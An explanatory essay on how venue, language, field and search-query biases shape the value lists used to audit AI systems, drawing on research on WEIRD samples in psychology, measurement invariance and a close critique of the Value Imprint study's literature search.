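# How publication and sampling biases enter the value lists used to audit AI

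## How a list of values becomes a test of an AI system

A value audit is a study that reports which human values an AI system, or the data behind it, expresses, favours or lacks. Researchers can't read values directly from a chatbot's reply, so they start with a value taxonomy, which is a list of values, usually grouped into categories, for labelling or scoring text. If the list contains honesty, fairness and security, the audit can report on those three values.

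Auditors take their lists from several places. The systematic review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that the most widely used list is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's set of ten basic values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) puts questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey, to 106 language models in about 31.8 million queries, then converts the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. *ABench* (2026) instead takes 16 core values, among them freedom, harmony and dedication, from official frameworks and sociological literature, and divides them into 158 narrower ones. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) puts four value systems side by side, which suggests that the field has not settled on one.

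The ABench taxonomy is literature-derived, meaning its entries come from published works rather than directly from people. Schwartz's values usually enter an audit through questionnaires, but psychologists developed those questionnaires in published research, so they depend on the literature too. The literature represents what people care about unevenly, because some countries, journals and academic fields supply far more of it than others. A value neglected by scholars in those that supply the most may never get onto the list.

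Some audits examine a model's answers, and others examine its training data, particularly the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers typically train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The record of answers and preferences is called a preference dataset. An auditor can label the values in both the preferred and the rejected answers. A value that is equally common in both may appear often in the dataset without the training favouring it.

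### From one reply to a headline

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether to turn down a job abroad because her father is growing frail. The chatbot answers that she owes a great deal to the parent who raised her, that being near him should probably come first, and that she might ask the employer about remote work.

The auditor's list has six entries: practical information, knowledge, duty, kindness, courtesy and fairness. Many readers would call the value in this reply filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents, but the list doesn't include it. The labeller hesitates between kindness and duty and picks duty. After 1,000 replies, the tally is 360 for practical information, 240 for knowledge, 130 for duty, 100 for kindness, 90 for courtesy and 80 for fairness. The auditor turns the counts into percentages, and a journalist who sees practical information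 at 36% and fairness at 8% writes that the chatbot puts facts before fairness.

In this example, the frail father's case was lost even though nobody was careless. Percentages do get passed on this way. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) calculated percentages for three training datasets, and these reached general readers through The Next Web's article *Research shows AI datasets have human values blind spots* (2025).

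### How a value fails to reach the list

Filial piety could have dropped out of the invented list at any of five stages. Somebody has to write about the value. At least one such work has to get published. At least one of the published works has to sit in a venue and a language that the reviewers search. At least one of those has to match their query. Finally, at least one has to pass screening, the step at which reviewers keep or discard the retrieved papers by stated criteria. Call these events W (written), U (published), V (venue and language), Q (query) and S (screening). Each can happen only if the one before it has happened, so the chance that the value reaches the list is a product of conditional probabilities:

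$$P(\text{on the list}) = P(W)\cdot P(U \mid W)\cdot P(V \mid U)\cdot P(Q \mid V)\cdot P(S \mid Q)$$

Suppose that equal numbers of people worldwide value personal autonomy and filial piety, and value them equally strongly. All the figures below are invented.

| Stage | Personal autonomy | Filial piety |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody writes about it | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| A work on it gets published | 0.90 | 0.75 |
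| A published work is in a searched venue and language | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| One of those works matches the query | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| One of the matches passes screening | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Chance of reaching the list | 0.46 | 0.11 |

Autonomy is about four times as likely to reach the list. A reviewer would probably notice the gap only at the third stage, where the ratio is only two to one. The rest of the difference comes from small disadvantages at the other stages, which multiply together.

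The number of papers on a value also matters. If every paper had an independent 1% chance of being among those the reviewers keep, a value with 300 papers would get at least one through about 95% of the time, and a value with 30 papers about 26% of the time. But the chances are not independent. If every paper on a value is in Korean and the reviewers search only in English, 300 papers do no better than 30, because each paper has zero chance of being found and therefore zero chance of being kept. The sampling frame is the set of sources from which a sample could be drawn, and papers outside it have no chance of inclusion, however carefully the reviewers screen the papers they find.

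Four skews do most of the work in this model:

- Venue: which journals and databases the reviewers search. The Value Imprint list, for example, came from nine journals.
- Geography: which countries the authors and their research participants come from, and in which languages they write.
- Domain: which academic fields count as being about values. Philosophers, nurses, theologians and anthropologists write about different ones.
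- Search query: which words a paper must contain. An article on gratitude that never uses the phrase "human value" will not match a search for it.

These biases overlap a good deal. A journal has a field, a language and a home country, so choosing nine journals also determines much of the geography and subject matter covered.

All four can produce sampling bias, a systematic difference between a sample and the population it stands for. Publication bias in the strict sense is a difference, caused by the results, between the work researchers did and the work that got published. For example, if a psychologist finds that a value predicts nothing of interest and doesn't publish the study, the published record will overrepresent values that predict something. Many writers also use the term more loosely, for the overrepresentation of certain topics, authors or languages. If journals printed every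 manuscript, strict publication bias would disappear, but sampling bias could remain, because reviewers who read only nine of ten journals would still miss everything in the tenth.

Publication bias in the strict sense, where a study's result affects whether it is published, probably matters less for value lists than sampling bias does, since a paper on gratitude brings gratitude to a reviewer's attention whatever its result. It could matter more for questionnaires, where a value may be included because a statistical pattern turned out as the researchers hoped. A wider search reduces sampling bias, but publication bias needs a different remedy because the search can't find studies that were never made public.

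### What a skewed list does to the results

The most obvious problem is that an audit cannot show that a system neglects a value if that value is missing from the audit's list. In the invented audit, fairness scores 8% and looks neglected, but filial piety has no score, so readers cannot tell whether the system neglects it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) names the ten values most underrepresented in models' moral judgments compared with people's, and those ten could only come from the 60 clusters in its taxonomy. The researchers built that taxonomy from the explanations that people and models gave, which ties it to the material they studied. However, the taxonomy still cannot be used to identify the neglect of a value that their extraction software failed to recognize.

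Readers are unlikely to notice the gap. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that sort a complex system's possible failures into branches. They found that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing from the diagrams. The diagrams listed failures, so applying the result to lists of values is an extrapolation, though not a large one.

An absent value can also be confused with an absent measurement. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested 35 model configurations in *STONIC* and pointed out that an evaluation can distinguish the two only if it reports coverage, the share of replies that yielded a usable answer. Where coverage was too low, they treated the comparison as unmeasured instead of entering a zero. Reporting coverage does not reveal a value that was never on the list, because every reply can receive a valid label without that value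 being measured.

The second distortion is that labellers, who have to put each label somewhere, force a reply into the nearest category. Survey researchers have measured the same effect in people. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election, which asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. When pollsters read out five options, 58% of voters chose the economy and only 8% gave an answer outside the list, though all were free to do so. When voters had to answer in their own words, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer that was not among the five. Adding "none of these" to a value taxonomy would therefore help, but perhaps not by much.

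The effect of closed lists is less clear when language models choose the answers. *GYROval* (2026) reports conflicting findings from three studies. In one, models' choices drifted towards random once the researchers had corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, the effects of cultural alignment, the match between a model's answers and a given culture's values, grew stronger when the fixed options were removed. The third found answers fairly consistent across formats. Results also vary with the software that labels the answers. When Chetvergov and colleagues ran five automatic scoring methods on the same free-text answers, one method found more than one active value in 95.7% of them and another in 0.3%. An auditor who used only the second method would conclude that models almost never weigh two values at once.

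Third, splitting or merging categories changes the shares. Merging duty, kindness, courtesy and fairness into a single "care for others" category gives it 400 of the 1,000 replies, against 360 for practical information. The headline becomes "Chatbot puts people first", although no label has changed. Merging practical information with knowledge as well puts facts ahead again, 600 to 400. A ranking of categories means little without a reason for where their boundaries are drawn.

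The categories in a value taxonomy depend partly on researchers' choices. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) extracted 2,288 distinct values from everyday dilemmas and combined them into 175 groups, then 33, then four. The researchers chose the number four, partly so that the framework would be clear to present. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a new grouping of 266 values that earlier researchers had extracted from chatbot conversations. Its four clusters only partly resemble the original categories.

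Category boundaries can affect labellers' judgments as well as the arithmetic. Fischhoff and his colleagues found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found that the way a problem divides the possibilities shifts the probabilities people assign to them. A 2025 replication mostly succeeded, with weaker effects. Category names also affect people's answers. In a Pew poll of January 2002, 52% of respondents wanted President Bush to focus on domestic policy and 34% on foreign policy. When pollsters offered other respondents "the war on terrorism" instead of foreign policy, 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism, even though foreign policy is the broader category that contains it.

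### When the same question means different things

The fourth distortion, which affects lists that come with a questionnaire, is that an item can mean different things to different groups. *Correction for measurement error in invariance testing* gives the example of an external locus of control, roughly the belief that outside forces govern what happens to a person. The idea has negative connotations in individualistic cultures and positive ones in collectivistic cultures, so a researcher who compares the two on one scale is comparing answers to different questions.

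Psychologists have a standard way to look for this problem. They treat a value as a factor, an unobserved trait that they infer from questionnaire items that people tend to answer alike. In the simplest model,

$$\text{answer} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{trait} + \text{noise}$$

The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept is where the answer starts when the trait is at zero. Measurement invariance is the property that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Researchers test it in three steps, which Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, set out along with the comparisons that each one permits:

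- Configural invariance: the same items reflect the same factors, in the same direction, in every group. The loadings may still differ in size.
- Metric invariance: the loadings are equal as well. One more unit of the trait raises the answer by the same amount everywhere, so researchers can compare correlations across groups.
- Scalar invariance: the intercepts are equal too. People with the same level of the trait give the same answer on average, whichever group they belong to. Only now can researchers compare group averages and read a difference as a difference in the trait.

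An invented example shows why the last step matters. A survey asks people in countries A and B how important it is to respect one's elders, on a scale from 1 to 7. The underlying trait runs from 0 to 10, and the loading is 0.5 in both countries. The intercept is 1 in A and 2 in B, because the translation used in B has a milder verb that is easier to agree with. If the true average is 6 in A and 5 in B, A's average answer is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.0 and B's is 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5, so B wrongly appears to be the more respectful country. Comparisons within each country remain valid, since one extra point on the answer scale still corresponds to two extra units of the trait in both. A chatbot that scores 4.5 on the same question would seem to "think like country B", but nobody knows its intercept.

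Zhang, Fokkema and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement invariance of the center for epidemiological studies depression scale (CES-D)*, compared 4,903 older people in China with 1,903 in the Netherlands on a 20-item depression scale. The loadings matched well enough, but some intercepts differed, meaning that people with the same underlying level of depression answered those items differently in the two countries. The researchers let those intercepts differ and then compared the averages, a compromise known as partial scalar invariance. Value questionnaires can have the same problem. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* notes that a short Schwartz questionnaire in European surveys passed the metric step but failed the scalar one. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, observe that strict invariance rarely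 holds and that researchers often compare the averages anyway.

Researchers disagree about whether failing a test of measurement invariance makes comparisons between countries invalid. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) argue in *Against the Mainstream* that the failures are an arithmetic artifact of scales with fixed ends. If nearly everyone in one country answers 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, the answers can vary little, so the statistics will differ from those of a country in the middle of the scale even if everyone understood the question alike. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of the key arguments are conceptually and statistically mistaken. The two sides disagree partly over whether a value is a trait that causes the answers or a score that researchers define by adding the answers up. If it is a score,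 the answers to different items need not correlate.

If the artifact argument is right, a failed test is weaker evidence that people understood the items differently. But a milder verb in one translation would still make the averages misleading. Passing the test doesn't settle the matter either. *To Check or Not to Check?* points out that the test doesn't detect an outside influence that affects all the items equally. If every item in country B had the milder verb, all the answers would shift up together, and the test would record the shift as more respect for elders.

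## Whom psychology studies and what it publishes

Psychologists wrote many of the questionnaires behind value taxonomies and much of the literature that compilers of value lists search. Since 2008, several groups of psychologists have counted who takes part in psychological studies and who writes them up. These counts show roughly how large the geographic skew is, although most cover psychology in general rather than research on values.

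In *The neglected 95%* (2008), the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett examined the samples used in six leading journals of the American Psychological Association from 2003 to 2007. He found that 68% of the samples came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which had about 12% of the world's population. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

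Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, gave the overrepresented group its name: WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. In a draft of the article, Henrich and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen American was 300 times more likely to take part in one of these studies than a randomly chosen person from outside the West. The figure follows from Arnett's counts. Americans were 5% of the world's population and supplied 68% of the samples, while non-Westerners were 88% of the population and supplied 4%:

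$$\frac{0.68/0.05}{0.04/0.88} \approx 299$$

(This treats every sample as equally large, so it is only a rough guide to the odds for any one person.)

### What the comparisons found

An unrepresentative sample does little harm if people everywhere respond alike. To check whether they do, Henrich and colleagues reviewed experiments that psychologists and anthropologists had run in several societies. One experiment used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Among 16 societies, American undergraduates were the most susceptible, and one line had to be about a fifth longer than the other before they judged the two equal. The illusion had no detectable effect on San foragers in the Kalahari.

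Another example is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Students in industrialized countries usually offer 40% to 50%, and they often reject offers below about 30%. A group of theorists built an evolutionary model to explain this, but it matched the students' behaviour only when they added reputation, so that players knew how their partners had behaved before. In some small-scale societies, however, people made low offers and did not reject them. The choice of participants had therefore affected the theory as well as the averages. Henrich and colleagues point out that if all the data had come from the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, the model would have fitted without reputation.

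The comparison most relevant to value lists is of moral reasoning. Lawrence Kohlberg's influential theory held that people first judge acts by the consequences for themselves, then by whether they uphold the social order, and finally by abstract principles of justice and individual rights. A review of data from 27 countries found this last level of reasoning in every Western urban sample but in no small-scale society. Lack of schooling can't fully explain this, since faculty members at Kuwait University scored below typical Western adults. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues proposed that two other ethics are common outside the West, one based on obligations to other people and one on a natural or divine order. A value list compiled from writing in Kohlberg's tradition would probably include many values about justice and rights and few from the other two ethics.

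Henrich and colleagues list similarities across very different societies, including the recognition of basic facial expressions and a rough sense of quantity, and they expect a full accounting to find many more. They deliberately left personal values out of their review because researchers already expected values to vary, and several large projects, including Schwartz's, had set out to map the variation. So their article isn't direct evidence that value questionnaires fail outside the West. Still, having people in many countries rate a list of values doesn't fix a list that was narrow to begin with. If people in 40 countries rate the same ten values, researchers learn how important those ten are in each country, but they learn nothing about values missing from the list.

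### The counts since 2008

Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2020), in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, re-examined the same six journals for 2014 to 2018. The American share of samples had fallen from 68% to 62%, and Europe's share had risen from 13% to 17%, making up most of the difference. Asia supplied 4% of samples, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East each supplied 1% or less. The majority world (Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, where most people live) accounted for 4% to 5% of authors and samples.

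Social psychologists had also become less dependent on students. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, the share of American samples made up of undergraduates fell from 67% to 39%. But Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, now supplied 43%. Its workers tend to be younger, more educated, more liberal and less religious than the general population, which makes them a poor replacement for students in research on values.

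Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) made the most recent count. In the 1,217 studies they covered, published in 2024 in six leading psychology journals, 59% of the samples were American. If the three American figures formed a single series, the share would be falling by about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, it would take more than a century to reach the American share of the world's population.

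Salari Rad, Martingano and Ginges (2018), in *Toward a psychology of Homo sapiens*, found that almost all the research in *Psychological Science*, the flagship journal of a different association, also relied on Western samples. *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants* counted the journal's samples from the first three months of 2023 and found that 9% came from non-Western countries, compared with 10% in both 2014 and 2017. The 2023 figure represents only six of 69 samples, so the apparent decline is not meaningful. A longer audit, *Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice*, covers 728 articles from 2019 to 2024. Over that period, researchers got much better at justifying their sample sizes and more careful about how far they generalized, but the places and people they studied became only a little more diverse.

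British journals look quite different at first. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, examined 661 quantitative articles from five journals of the British Psychological Society, published from 2021 to 2023. Only 20% of the samples came from the United Kingdom and 18% from the United States, and the West as a whole supplied 68%. That is far below the 90% or more in the American journals. However, the counts follow different rules:

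| Count | Western share | Eastern Europe | Samples with no stated country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalmayer and colleagues, six APA journals, 2014–2018 | 93% | Counted within Europe | Assigned to the authors' country if they all shared one |
| Salari Rad and colleagues, *Psychological Science*, 2014 | 94% | Counted within Europe | Left out |
| Petrutiu and colleagues, five British journals, 2021–2023 | 68% | Counted separately | Kept in the total, at 13% |

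Leaving out the samples in British journals with no stated country raises the Western share from 68% to 78%, and also counting Eastern Europe as Western raises it to 83%. The remaining gap of about ten points may be real, or it may come from the later years and the different mix of journals. Of the five British journals, the *British Journal of Psychology* appears to be the least Western, at 58%, but a quarter of its samples have no stated country. Leaving those out raises its share to 78% and makes the *British Journal of Developmental Psychology* the least Western, at 68%.

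The American share also depends on what counts as one sample. To match Arnett's method, Thalmayer and colleagues counted each country once per article, so an article with six American studies and one German study counted as half American. When they counted every sample separately, the American share rose from 62% to 67% overall, and from 60% to 74% in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Counting individual people would create a different problem, because a few enormous datasets probably account for most of them. The 728 articles in the longer audit of *Psychological Science* had over 200 million participants in total.

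All these figures cover prominent journals, and the rest of the literature could differ. *Accelerating the science and practice of psychology beyond WEIRD biases* acknowledges this about the APA counts but notes that other reviews found similar results. As a rough check, Thalmayer and colleagues looked at a database of 763,780 peer-reviewed articles from 2014 to 2018. Only 6% mentioned Africa, Asia, Latin America, South America or the Middle East, although authors who live in those regions may see no need to name them.

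Sampling bias also varies by field. *Go WILD, Not WEIRD* compares six leading psychology journals with four journals in the cognitive science of religion. European and English-speaking countries supplied 92% of the studies in the psychology journals, while the West supplied 67% in the religion journals. Africa supplied under 1% in psychology and 7% in religion. Thalmayer and colleagues think social and personality psychology may be the most international branches of psychology, and they cite Schwartz's research on values as an example. In the personality section of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 13% of samples came from outside Europe and the English-speaking countries, about double the average for the six journals. Research on values is therefore probably less skewed than psychology as a whole, though still hardly representative.

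For a literature-derived list, the authors may matter more than the participants, because the list contains whatever the authors thought worth writing about. From 2014 to 2018, 64% of first authors in the six APA journals worked in the United States, down from 73% a decade earlier, and under 4% worked outside Europe and the English-speaking countries. Among editorial board members, who help decide what gets published, 82% worked in the United States, the same share as in 2008, and none worked in Africa or the Middle East. Where psychologists work is an imperfect guide to their background, since many academics work outside the country they were born in, but those who move to the United States still need to interest American editors.

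### What papers leave out about their samples

Someone compiling a value list could allow for some of this skew if papers clearly described their samples, but papers often don't. Singal (2018), in *Psychology research is still fixated on a tiny fraction of humans*, cites Salari Rad and colleagues' figures for the 2014 issues of *Psychological Science*. Over 72% of abstracts gave no information about the population sampled. Over 85% of the studies did not discuss how culture or context might have affected the findings, and 84% did not suggest studying the question in other cultures.

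This matters because reviewers commonly screen papers by title and abstract before reading any in full, so they may never see the line in the methods section that says the participants were students at one American university. The full text may also omit demographic details. In the British journals, authors reported participants' gender for about 95% of samples, but education for only 53%, race for 37% and socioeconomic status for 27%. Martingano and colleagues found that demographic reporting had improved substantially since 2014, though authors still frequently left out race, ethnicity, education and socioeconomic status.

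Thalmayer and colleagues cite an analysis in which studies of mostly White or mostly male samples were less likely than others to mention race or gender in the title. If the same is true of countries, a paper on American students might be called "Gratitude and life satisfaction", and a similar paper from Ghana "Gratitude among Ghanaian nurses". Someone compiling a list of universal human values might then keep the first and set aside the second as a local study, though each covers only one country.

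### Untested questionnaires and unpublished failures

Researchers can also publish group comparisons based on value questionnaires without testing for measurement invariance, which means checking that the questions work the same way in each group. In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2023) reviewed 426 psychology articles with openly available data and found 929 comparisons of average scores on self-report scales in 96 of them. The original researchers had tested measurement invariance for only 4% of these comparisons, and Maassen and colleagues could not reproduce any of the reported tests.

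They then ran 174 tests of their own on comparisons with enough data. Only 26% reached scalar invariance, the level usually thought necessary for comparing averages, and 58% failed completely. Where the groups did not share a basic structure, the number of factors differed between them in nearly half of cases, so what looked like one trait in one group might look like two in another.

These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to value questionnaires. The articles came from two journals, according to *Replication data for the dire disregard of measurement invariance* (2022), and many of the comparisons were between experimental conditions or points in time, not countries. Well-known value questionnaires have also had more scrutiny than the average scale. But comparing countries often involves translating the questionnaire, which is another possible source of failure.

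Whether any of this is publication bias in the strict sense is harder to say. A test that nobody ran has no result to suppress. Publication bias would require researchers to run tests and then hold back the failures, or journals to turn the failures down, and a published article looks the same whether its authors never ran a test or ran one and kept quiet about it. The possible effect is large, though. Suppose that a share $p$ of all tests pass, that researchers publish every pass, and that they publish only a fraction $r$ of the failures. Then

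$$\text{share of published tests that pass} = \frac{p}{p + r(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.26$, as in the new tests, and an invented $r$ of 0.2, about 64% of published tests would pass. A reader would conclude that most scales work across populations, when about three quarters don't. Estimating $r$ would require a record of the tests that researchers planned or ran, which published articles don't provide.

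Dropping the questions that people in different countries understand differently would also introduce bias. The remaining questions would be easier to compare, but they would cover the values that different societies conceive of in much the same way, and a value that takes a distinctive form in one region would tend to disappear. If the researchers don't report what they removed, an auditor who borrows the questionnaire can't know what is missing.

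### Objections to the critique

Psychologists disagreed about Arnett's argument from the start. In *The neglected 95%, a challenge to psychology's philosophy of science*, Arnett (2009) answered two comments that supported it and two that opposed it, and identified the general problem as the philosophy of science that dominated American psychology.

Sherman (2024) argued in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research* that journals and funders now demand diverse samples even from basic research, which doesn't need them because its purpose is to test theories. Suppose a theory predicts that people rely more on stereotypes when their minds are busy. A psychologist can test this by asking some students to count backwards by thirteens while they form an impression of a stranger, then checking whether they stereotype more than students who aren't counting. The result supports or undermines the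 theory, but it doesn't show how common the effect is worldwide. Sherman compares this to research on cells, where biologists use genetically identical mice without worrying whether they are typical of all mice.

He admits that psychologists, himself included, often write "people" when they mean their participants, but he would rather correct the wording than change the samples. Time and money are limited, and running a study in another country may leave too little of either to check that an experimental task, such as counting backwards, keeps participants' minds busy. He also distinguishes convenience samples from WEIRD ones. He argues that researchers anywhere should be free to study whoever is nearby, and that journals shouldn't require researchers outside the West to add a Western comparison group.

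This is a reasonable defence of a lot of psychology, but it doesn't cover value lists. Sherman accepts that applied research needs a sample representative of the people it is meant for. An auditor who reports that a chatbot neglects certain human values is making a claim about what people in general value, which is the kind of generalization he says basic research does not support. So his argument works for the psychologist who ran the original study, but not for the compiler who later treats many such studies as an inventory of human values. He also proposes not requiring authors to specify their samples where the theory doesn't call for it, which would make the compiler's job harder. His claim that diverse scientists matter more than diverse samples, because they ask different questions, does fit lists drawn from the literature well.

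Another objection is that culture may matter less than the critics believe. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated psychological experiments in many countries, found little evidence that the effects varied with culture. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* replies that the project did not choose its experiments with cultural differences in mind. One experiment tested whether people link the north or south of a city with wealth. The original study compared the United States with Hong Kong, but the project extended it to places where people had no particular reason to make that link. Even if the project's result holds up, it concerns experimental effects. People in two countries can respond alike to a laboratory task and still differ greatly in how important they consider a value.

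The complaint that "WEIRD" lumps unlike societies together is harder to answer, and it applies at least as strongly to "non-WEIRD". The evidence Henrich and colleagues collected doesn't fit neatly into two groups. The Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea made higher offers in the Ultimatum Game than Americans did. In a game where players could pay to punish one another, a Chinese sample behaved much like Swiss students, while participants in several other places punished people for being too generous. Americans also differ from other Westerners, and American students differ from other Americans. Henrich and colleagues warned against reading their comparisons as a single scale.

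Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) developed a measure of the cultural distance between societies that can take any population as its starting point. Someone compiling a value list could use it to measure how far a neglected community is from the ones that supply most of the literature. This distance is more informative than whether the community's country is Western.

Distance between countries can still mislead if the participants are unusual for their country. *Generalizability is not optional* warns that online users and highly educated students in "non-WEIRD" societies present similar problems to WEIRD samples. Petrutiu and colleagues cite evidence that people with more formal education in less WEIRD countries are culturally closer to Americans. Adding university students from ten more countries to a value survey may therefore add less variety than the survey's geographic spread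 suggests, and adding farmers from one of those countries may add more.

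## The Value Imprint list, drawn from nine English-language journals

In October 2023, Obi and colleagues at Purdue University in Indiana searched nine academic journals for papers about human values. They grouped the values they found into seven categories, then used the categories to audit three datasets for training chatbots. Their study, *Value Imprint*, is the best documented case of a value list drawn from academic literature, because they recorded their query, the number of results from each journal and the number of papers they discarded for each reason. This openness makes the study easy to criticize, but audits with no explanation of where their list came from may well have worse problems.

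### From 13,363 results to 120 papers

The researchers searched for "human value", set no limit on publication date and sorted the results by relevance. Eight of the journals publish philosophy, and the ninth, *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, publishes social research on science and technology.

| Journal | Results | Papers collected | Share collected | Works cited in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
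| *The Journal of Philosophy* | 4,136 | 208 | 5% | 6 |
| *Ethics* | 3,769 | 400 | 11% | 18 |
| *The Journal of Value Inquiry* | 1,964 | 231 | 12% | 20 |
| *Science, Technology, & Human Values* | 1,744 | 581 | 33% | 16 |
| *The Philosophical Review* | 544 | 240 | 44% | 2 |
| *The Journal of Ethics* | 384 | 175 | 46% | 16 |
| *Noûs* | 541 | 269 | 50% | 10 |
| *Utilitas* | 280 | 256 | 91% | 16 |
| *Axiomathes* | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
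| Total | 13,363 | 2,361 | 18% | 104 |

(The taxonomy cites six more works under the names of other publications. Three are from supplements to *Noûs*, and three are reprints of articles from *The Journal of Philosophy* or *Science, Technology, & Human Values*.)

The researchers collected 91% of the search results from *Utilitas*, which specializes in utilitarianism and related questions, but only 5% of those from *The Journal of Philosophy*, which covers all of philosophy. They give no rule for where they stopped. Sorting by relevance helps if the software ranks papers well, but a ranking for "human value" probably favours papers that use those words.

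After removing 35 duplicates, the Value Imprint researchers had 2,326 papers to screen. They excluded 158 that they couldn't get in full, 425 that were not research articles and 1,623 that did not discuss values in a way relevant to AI. That left 120 papers. The published taxonomy cites only 110 works, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers also left 11,002 results uncollected. If they had kept these at the same rate as the papers they did collect, they would have added about 560 papers. The true figure is probably lower, since the most relevant results should have come first. But even at a fifth of that rate, they would have added about 110, nearly doubling the evidence behind the list. It is unclear whether those papers would have added any new values, since more papers on a value already listed, such as justice, would not have changed the list.

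*Axiomathes* may have dropped out merely because it changed its name. The search returned one result, surprisingly few for a journal with about thirty years of issues. According to a library record, AGGB-Katalog's *Axiomathes*, the title ended in December 2022 and the journal became *Global Philosophy*. If the database had filed the older issues under the new name, a search under the old one ten months later would have missed nearly everything. In *The Ideal of Global Philosophy in an Age of Deglobalization*, the editor, Symons (2023), hoped the change of name would signal publishing less tied to the English-speaking world and Western Europe.

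### Skews in the search

The English-language requirement excluded no papers because the researchers had already chosen journals that publish in English. Reporting only that no papers were excluded could therefore hide any effect that language had on the list.

This matters more because philosophers who write in English mostly draw little on work in other languages. In *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy*, Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues (2017) checked 3,556 citations in 93 articles from twelve leading English-language philosophy journals and found that 97% were to works originally written in English. They counted translations by their original language, so a citation to Confucius in English translation would have counted as Chinese, but the remaining citations were all to works in ancient Greek, Latin, German, French and Italian. Of the 2,166 citations to works from 2000 onwards,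 only one was to a work not originally written in English.

Philosophy journals in other languages cite more foreign-language work than English-language journals do. In leading Spanish-language journals, 20% of citations were to works in Spanish and 44% to works in English. In leading Chinese-language journals, 32% were to works in Chinese and 44% to works in English. The Chinese figures exclude three journals on the history of Chinese philosophy, which cited work in their own language as heavily as the English-language journals did. Influence runs mostly from English-language philosophy to other traditions, so a reviewer who reads only English-language journals learns little about those traditions second-hand.

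The people who run these journals are also geographically concentrated. Schwitzgebel and colleagues looked up 562 editorial board members at 15 leading journals and found that 96% worked in English-speaking countries. Only four members worked in a non-English-speaking country outside Europe.

Four of the twelve journals in the citation count are among Obi and colleagues' nine: *The Philosophical Review*, *The Journal of Philosophy*, *Noûs* and *Ethics*. They supplied 47% of the papers collected but only about a third of the works cited in the taxonomy. Authors in the other five journals may cite more widely. Citations also don't fully show which values a paper discusses, since a philosopher can write about duties to parents without citing anybody from a tradition that stresses them. I would guess the insularity carries over, but the citation count is direct evidence for only part of the list.

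Choosing philosophy journals also excluded psychology, anthropology, religious studies and nursing. Philosophers tend to write about values that raise philosophical difficulties, and these aren't always the values people live by. Of the 33 works cited for justice and rights, five are about animals and two are about amnesties. None of the 110 titles mentions family, religion, tradition, honour or loyalty.

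*Science, Technology, & Human Values* supplied a quarter of all the papers collected, possibly because its name contains the search phrase and the software matched papers on the name alone. Of the 110 works cited, 42 appeared between 2021 and 2023, although the researchers set no date limit.

Screening for relevance to AI removed far more papers than any other criterion, excluding 70% of the papers screened and 93% of those that were accessible research articles. To pass, a paper had to discuss a core value relevant to developing, deploying or examining AI systems, such as justice, fairness, autonomy, privacy, transparency, accountability, safety or human dignity. Obi and colleagues relied on what they call their informed subjective judgment, and they report no measure of how often two screeners agreed. Another team might have chosen a very different set of papers from the 120 they kept.

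The rule for selecting papers gives justice, fairness, autonomy and dignity as examples, which are values that AI ethicists already discuss. As one would expect from such a rule, the justice and rights category was based on the most works. A paper on caring for elderly parents could easily have been excluded, even though people ask chatbots about their parents.

Finally, the researchers assigned each paper the one value they thought dominated it. They put the article "Liberty, security, and fairness" under well-being and peace, so it added nothing to the count for justice. This probably affected fairness little, since plenty of other papers cover it, but a value that philosophers usually discuss alongside a more prominent one could be left off the list entirely.

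### The seven categories

Obi and colleagues grouped similar values into categories, checked that each value was part of its category, and then checked that the values in a category belonged to roughly the same ethical theory. The last column below gives each category's share of the 6,501 items they later labelled by hand.

| Category | Some of its values | Works cited | Share of labelled items |
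|---|---|---|---|
| Justice, human and animal rights | Fairness, autonomy, dignity | 33 | 3.1% |
| Well-being and peace | Pleasure, health, security | 22 | 5.9% |
| Duty and accountability | Privacy, integrity, trustworthiness | 15 | 9.5% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | Discernment, creativity, skill | 14 | 30.7% |
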